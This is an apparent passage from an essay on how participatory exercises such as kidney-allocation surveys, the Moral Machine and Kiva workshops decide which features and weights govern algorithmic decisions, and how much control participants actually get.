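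The general formula treats each group's weights as an arrow of the same length. If $\alpha$ is the minority's share of the population and $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows, the average points at an angle $\varphi$ from the majority's arrow, where

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\alpha \sin\theta}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\theta}$$

The minority wins a share $\varphi/\theta$ of the disputes, and this share shrinks as the groups disagree more sharply. In the example, the arrows are at right angles. If the angle were 150 degrees, the same minority would win only about 16% of disputes.

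People might also exaggerate their views to pull the average towards them. Feffer and colleagues find that when people do this, their stated views don't always settle, and that when they do, the majority wins every dispute. They discuss alternatives such as following the preferences of one person picked at random, which would give a third of the population a third of the decisions. Freedman's kidney exchange algorithm similarly draws a new set of weights for each arrival. But a patient may find it hard to accept that she missed out on a kidney because the algorithm happened to draw someone else's opinion.

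### Expertise

A list of features is a rule that rests partly on predictions. For example, whether tissue match should count depends on how much it improves survival, which voters can easily get wrong. *Who should decide* uses the example of a university department hiring a new colleague, where most people would want some combination of the university's own members and perhaps outside experts to choose. A kidney policy seems to need a similar combination.

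Clark and colleagues give a rare detailed account of how such a combination worked. They chose most features and levels for their pilot after talking to clinicians, but invited participants to suggest others and rank them. Early on, some participants objected that including employment as a feature discriminated against retired people and those too ill to work. The researchers then asked all the participants about it and removed the feature because most wanted it gone. They also changed the pilot to count adult dependents as well as children, as participants wanted.

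Clark and colleagues left out two features that participants ranked highly: whether patients follow medical advice, and whether their illness was "self-inflicted". Medical advisers said that doctors wouldn't give a transplant to patients who seemed likely to ignore advice, and that alcohol and drugs rarely cause the need for a kidney transplant, unlike a liver transplant.

The advice about alcohol corrected a factual mistake, which is an expert's job. But if doctors already turn away patients who seem unreliable, somebody has decided that reliability matters, and leaving it out of the survey keeps respondents from questioning that decision. The researchers also lowered the oldest patient's age to 65, because clinicians said that transplants were less likely after that. The survey therefore couldn't show whether people thought doctors were passing over 70-year-olds unfairly.

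Experts can avoid this by keeping the question and explaining the facts. They could tell participants how rarely drinking causes kidney failure, then ask whether drinking should count in those few cases. This would lengthen the survey and might tire participants, which Clark and colleagues took seriously because many kidney patients suffer from fatigue.

### Agreement and truth

A group's list of features may still be wrong even if the group has good information and the list violates nobody's rights. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), the philosopher John Harris attacks what he takes to be the reasoning behind the Moral Machine. On his account, researchers find out what the public prefers, claim from this that people accept those preferences, treat the acceptance as moral permission, and program cars accordingly. Harris thinks the reasoning fails at every step. People who approve of a car that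 would kill a stranger can't give anyone permission to kill him by approving of it.

Awad and colleagues can reply that they don't claim this authority for the public. They say that people who write ethical rules for machines should at least be aware of public morality, and those people could still reject some of it. Awad told Leventhal that the project aimed to encourage public discussion and to measure cultural preferences. He added that people might be more willing to adopt the technology if they felt included.

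This answers Harris's strongest charge, but it also weakens the argument for letting the public's list govern. If opinion matters because it predicts acceptance, a government could study it for ways to make an unpopular policy more acceptable without changing the policy. But if people are owed a say, officials should at least have to respond to what they say and explain why they depart from it.

A different reply is that agreement can be evidence of truth. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a large group can be much more reliable than its members. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. The result also depends on independence, which is undermined when everyone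 is shown the same set of features. If every profile mentions drinking and none mentions how much a patient's children need her, the participants may all make the same mistake.

Another reason to give people authority doesn't depend on their being right. Citizens disagree about which features should count, and no neutral party can settle the matter for them. A fair vote at least gives their judgments equal respect, and we normally obey laws we think mistaken if parliament passed them properly. This reason supports a public decision with rules, debate and a way to reverse it later much more strongly than it supports a survey of people who didn't know their answers would be used to make law.

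Fung and Gray describe a more modest use for the all-affected principle, which is to prompt an investigation when a policy harms some people's important interests and they have no way to influence it. They also note that influence can take weaker forms than a vote, such as a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect people. A hospital under such a duty could reject a feature that patients had proposed, but only after considering it.

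### How much control participants get

People can take part in an exercise and still have almost no influence on it. Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi (2020) discuss this problem in *What If I Don't Like Any of the Choices?*, with the example of algorithms that assign children to public schools. Families rank schools, and the algorithm follows their rankings as closely as it can. A parent may think that every school on the list is bad, or that the city should fund them more equally, but she can't express either view by ranking them. Robertson and Salehi argue that optimising for preferences expressed this way can even hold back progress towards justice.

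The same thing can happen with kidneys. A patient who thinks the government should do more to recruit donors is still asked which of two strangers should go without a kidney. If she answers, her answer helps support a policy she may see as a distraction.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) offers a scale for comparing how much control projects give people. From least to most control, its levels are consulting people, including them, collaborating with them, and letting them own the project. People who are only consulted give opinions on a system that others have planned, while owners can help decide what the system is for. The next table applies the same idea to the features themselves.

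| Exercise | Could participants weigh features? | Could they remove one? | Could they add one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Yes | No | No |
| American kidney exercise | Yes, as advice | Only by commenting | Only by commenting |
| Kidney exchange study | Yes, in the second survey | They could object in the first | They could propose in the first |
| British kidney survey | Yes | Yes, in the pilot | They could propose in the pilot |
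| Food donation study | Yes | Yes, from their own model | No |

Whoever recruits the participants also has considerable power. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved participants. Researchers usually did the recruiting, and most projects recruited people who would use the system or who supplied and labelled its data. Some projects left out people with a less direct connection to the system, such as patients in a project on a tool for healthcare workers. The food donation study also left out the people who eat the food.

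In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) gave participants much more control over the list. They worked with Kiva, a nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders, so it affects which borrowers get noticed. The researchers ran three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions, for nine employees from five departments.

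The employees named the factors that mattered for fairness themselves, starting from stories about times they had worried that something at work was unfair. In the second session they added factors they had missed, and the group kept updating the list. They then chose the three most important factors, discussed how to weigh them, and described what the resulting recommendations would look like. If they disliked a factor's effect, they could discuss it straight away, whereas the kidney exchange participants who proposed features never saw the profiles based on those features.

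Some of their concerns would be hard to anticipate in a fixed list. One employee pointed out that lenders would probably prefer a borrower with a large, clear photograph of a smiling face, which is unfair to the others. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the page, as farmers' markets sometimes do with stalls. One was reluctant to go too far in telling lenders what was fair, which he compared to "playing God".

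Kiva's borrowers and lenders didn't take part in the workshops. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues chose employees because they will decide what Kiva does next and understand the trade-offs between the groups they work with. These are good reasons if the aim is a list that Kiva will use. However, one of the most popular measures of fairness in the workshops was how many lenders lend again. One employee argued that returning lenders would put in more money and so help more borrowers, which is probably true overall. But a borrower whose loan keeps appearing at the bottom of the page might have chosen a different measure.
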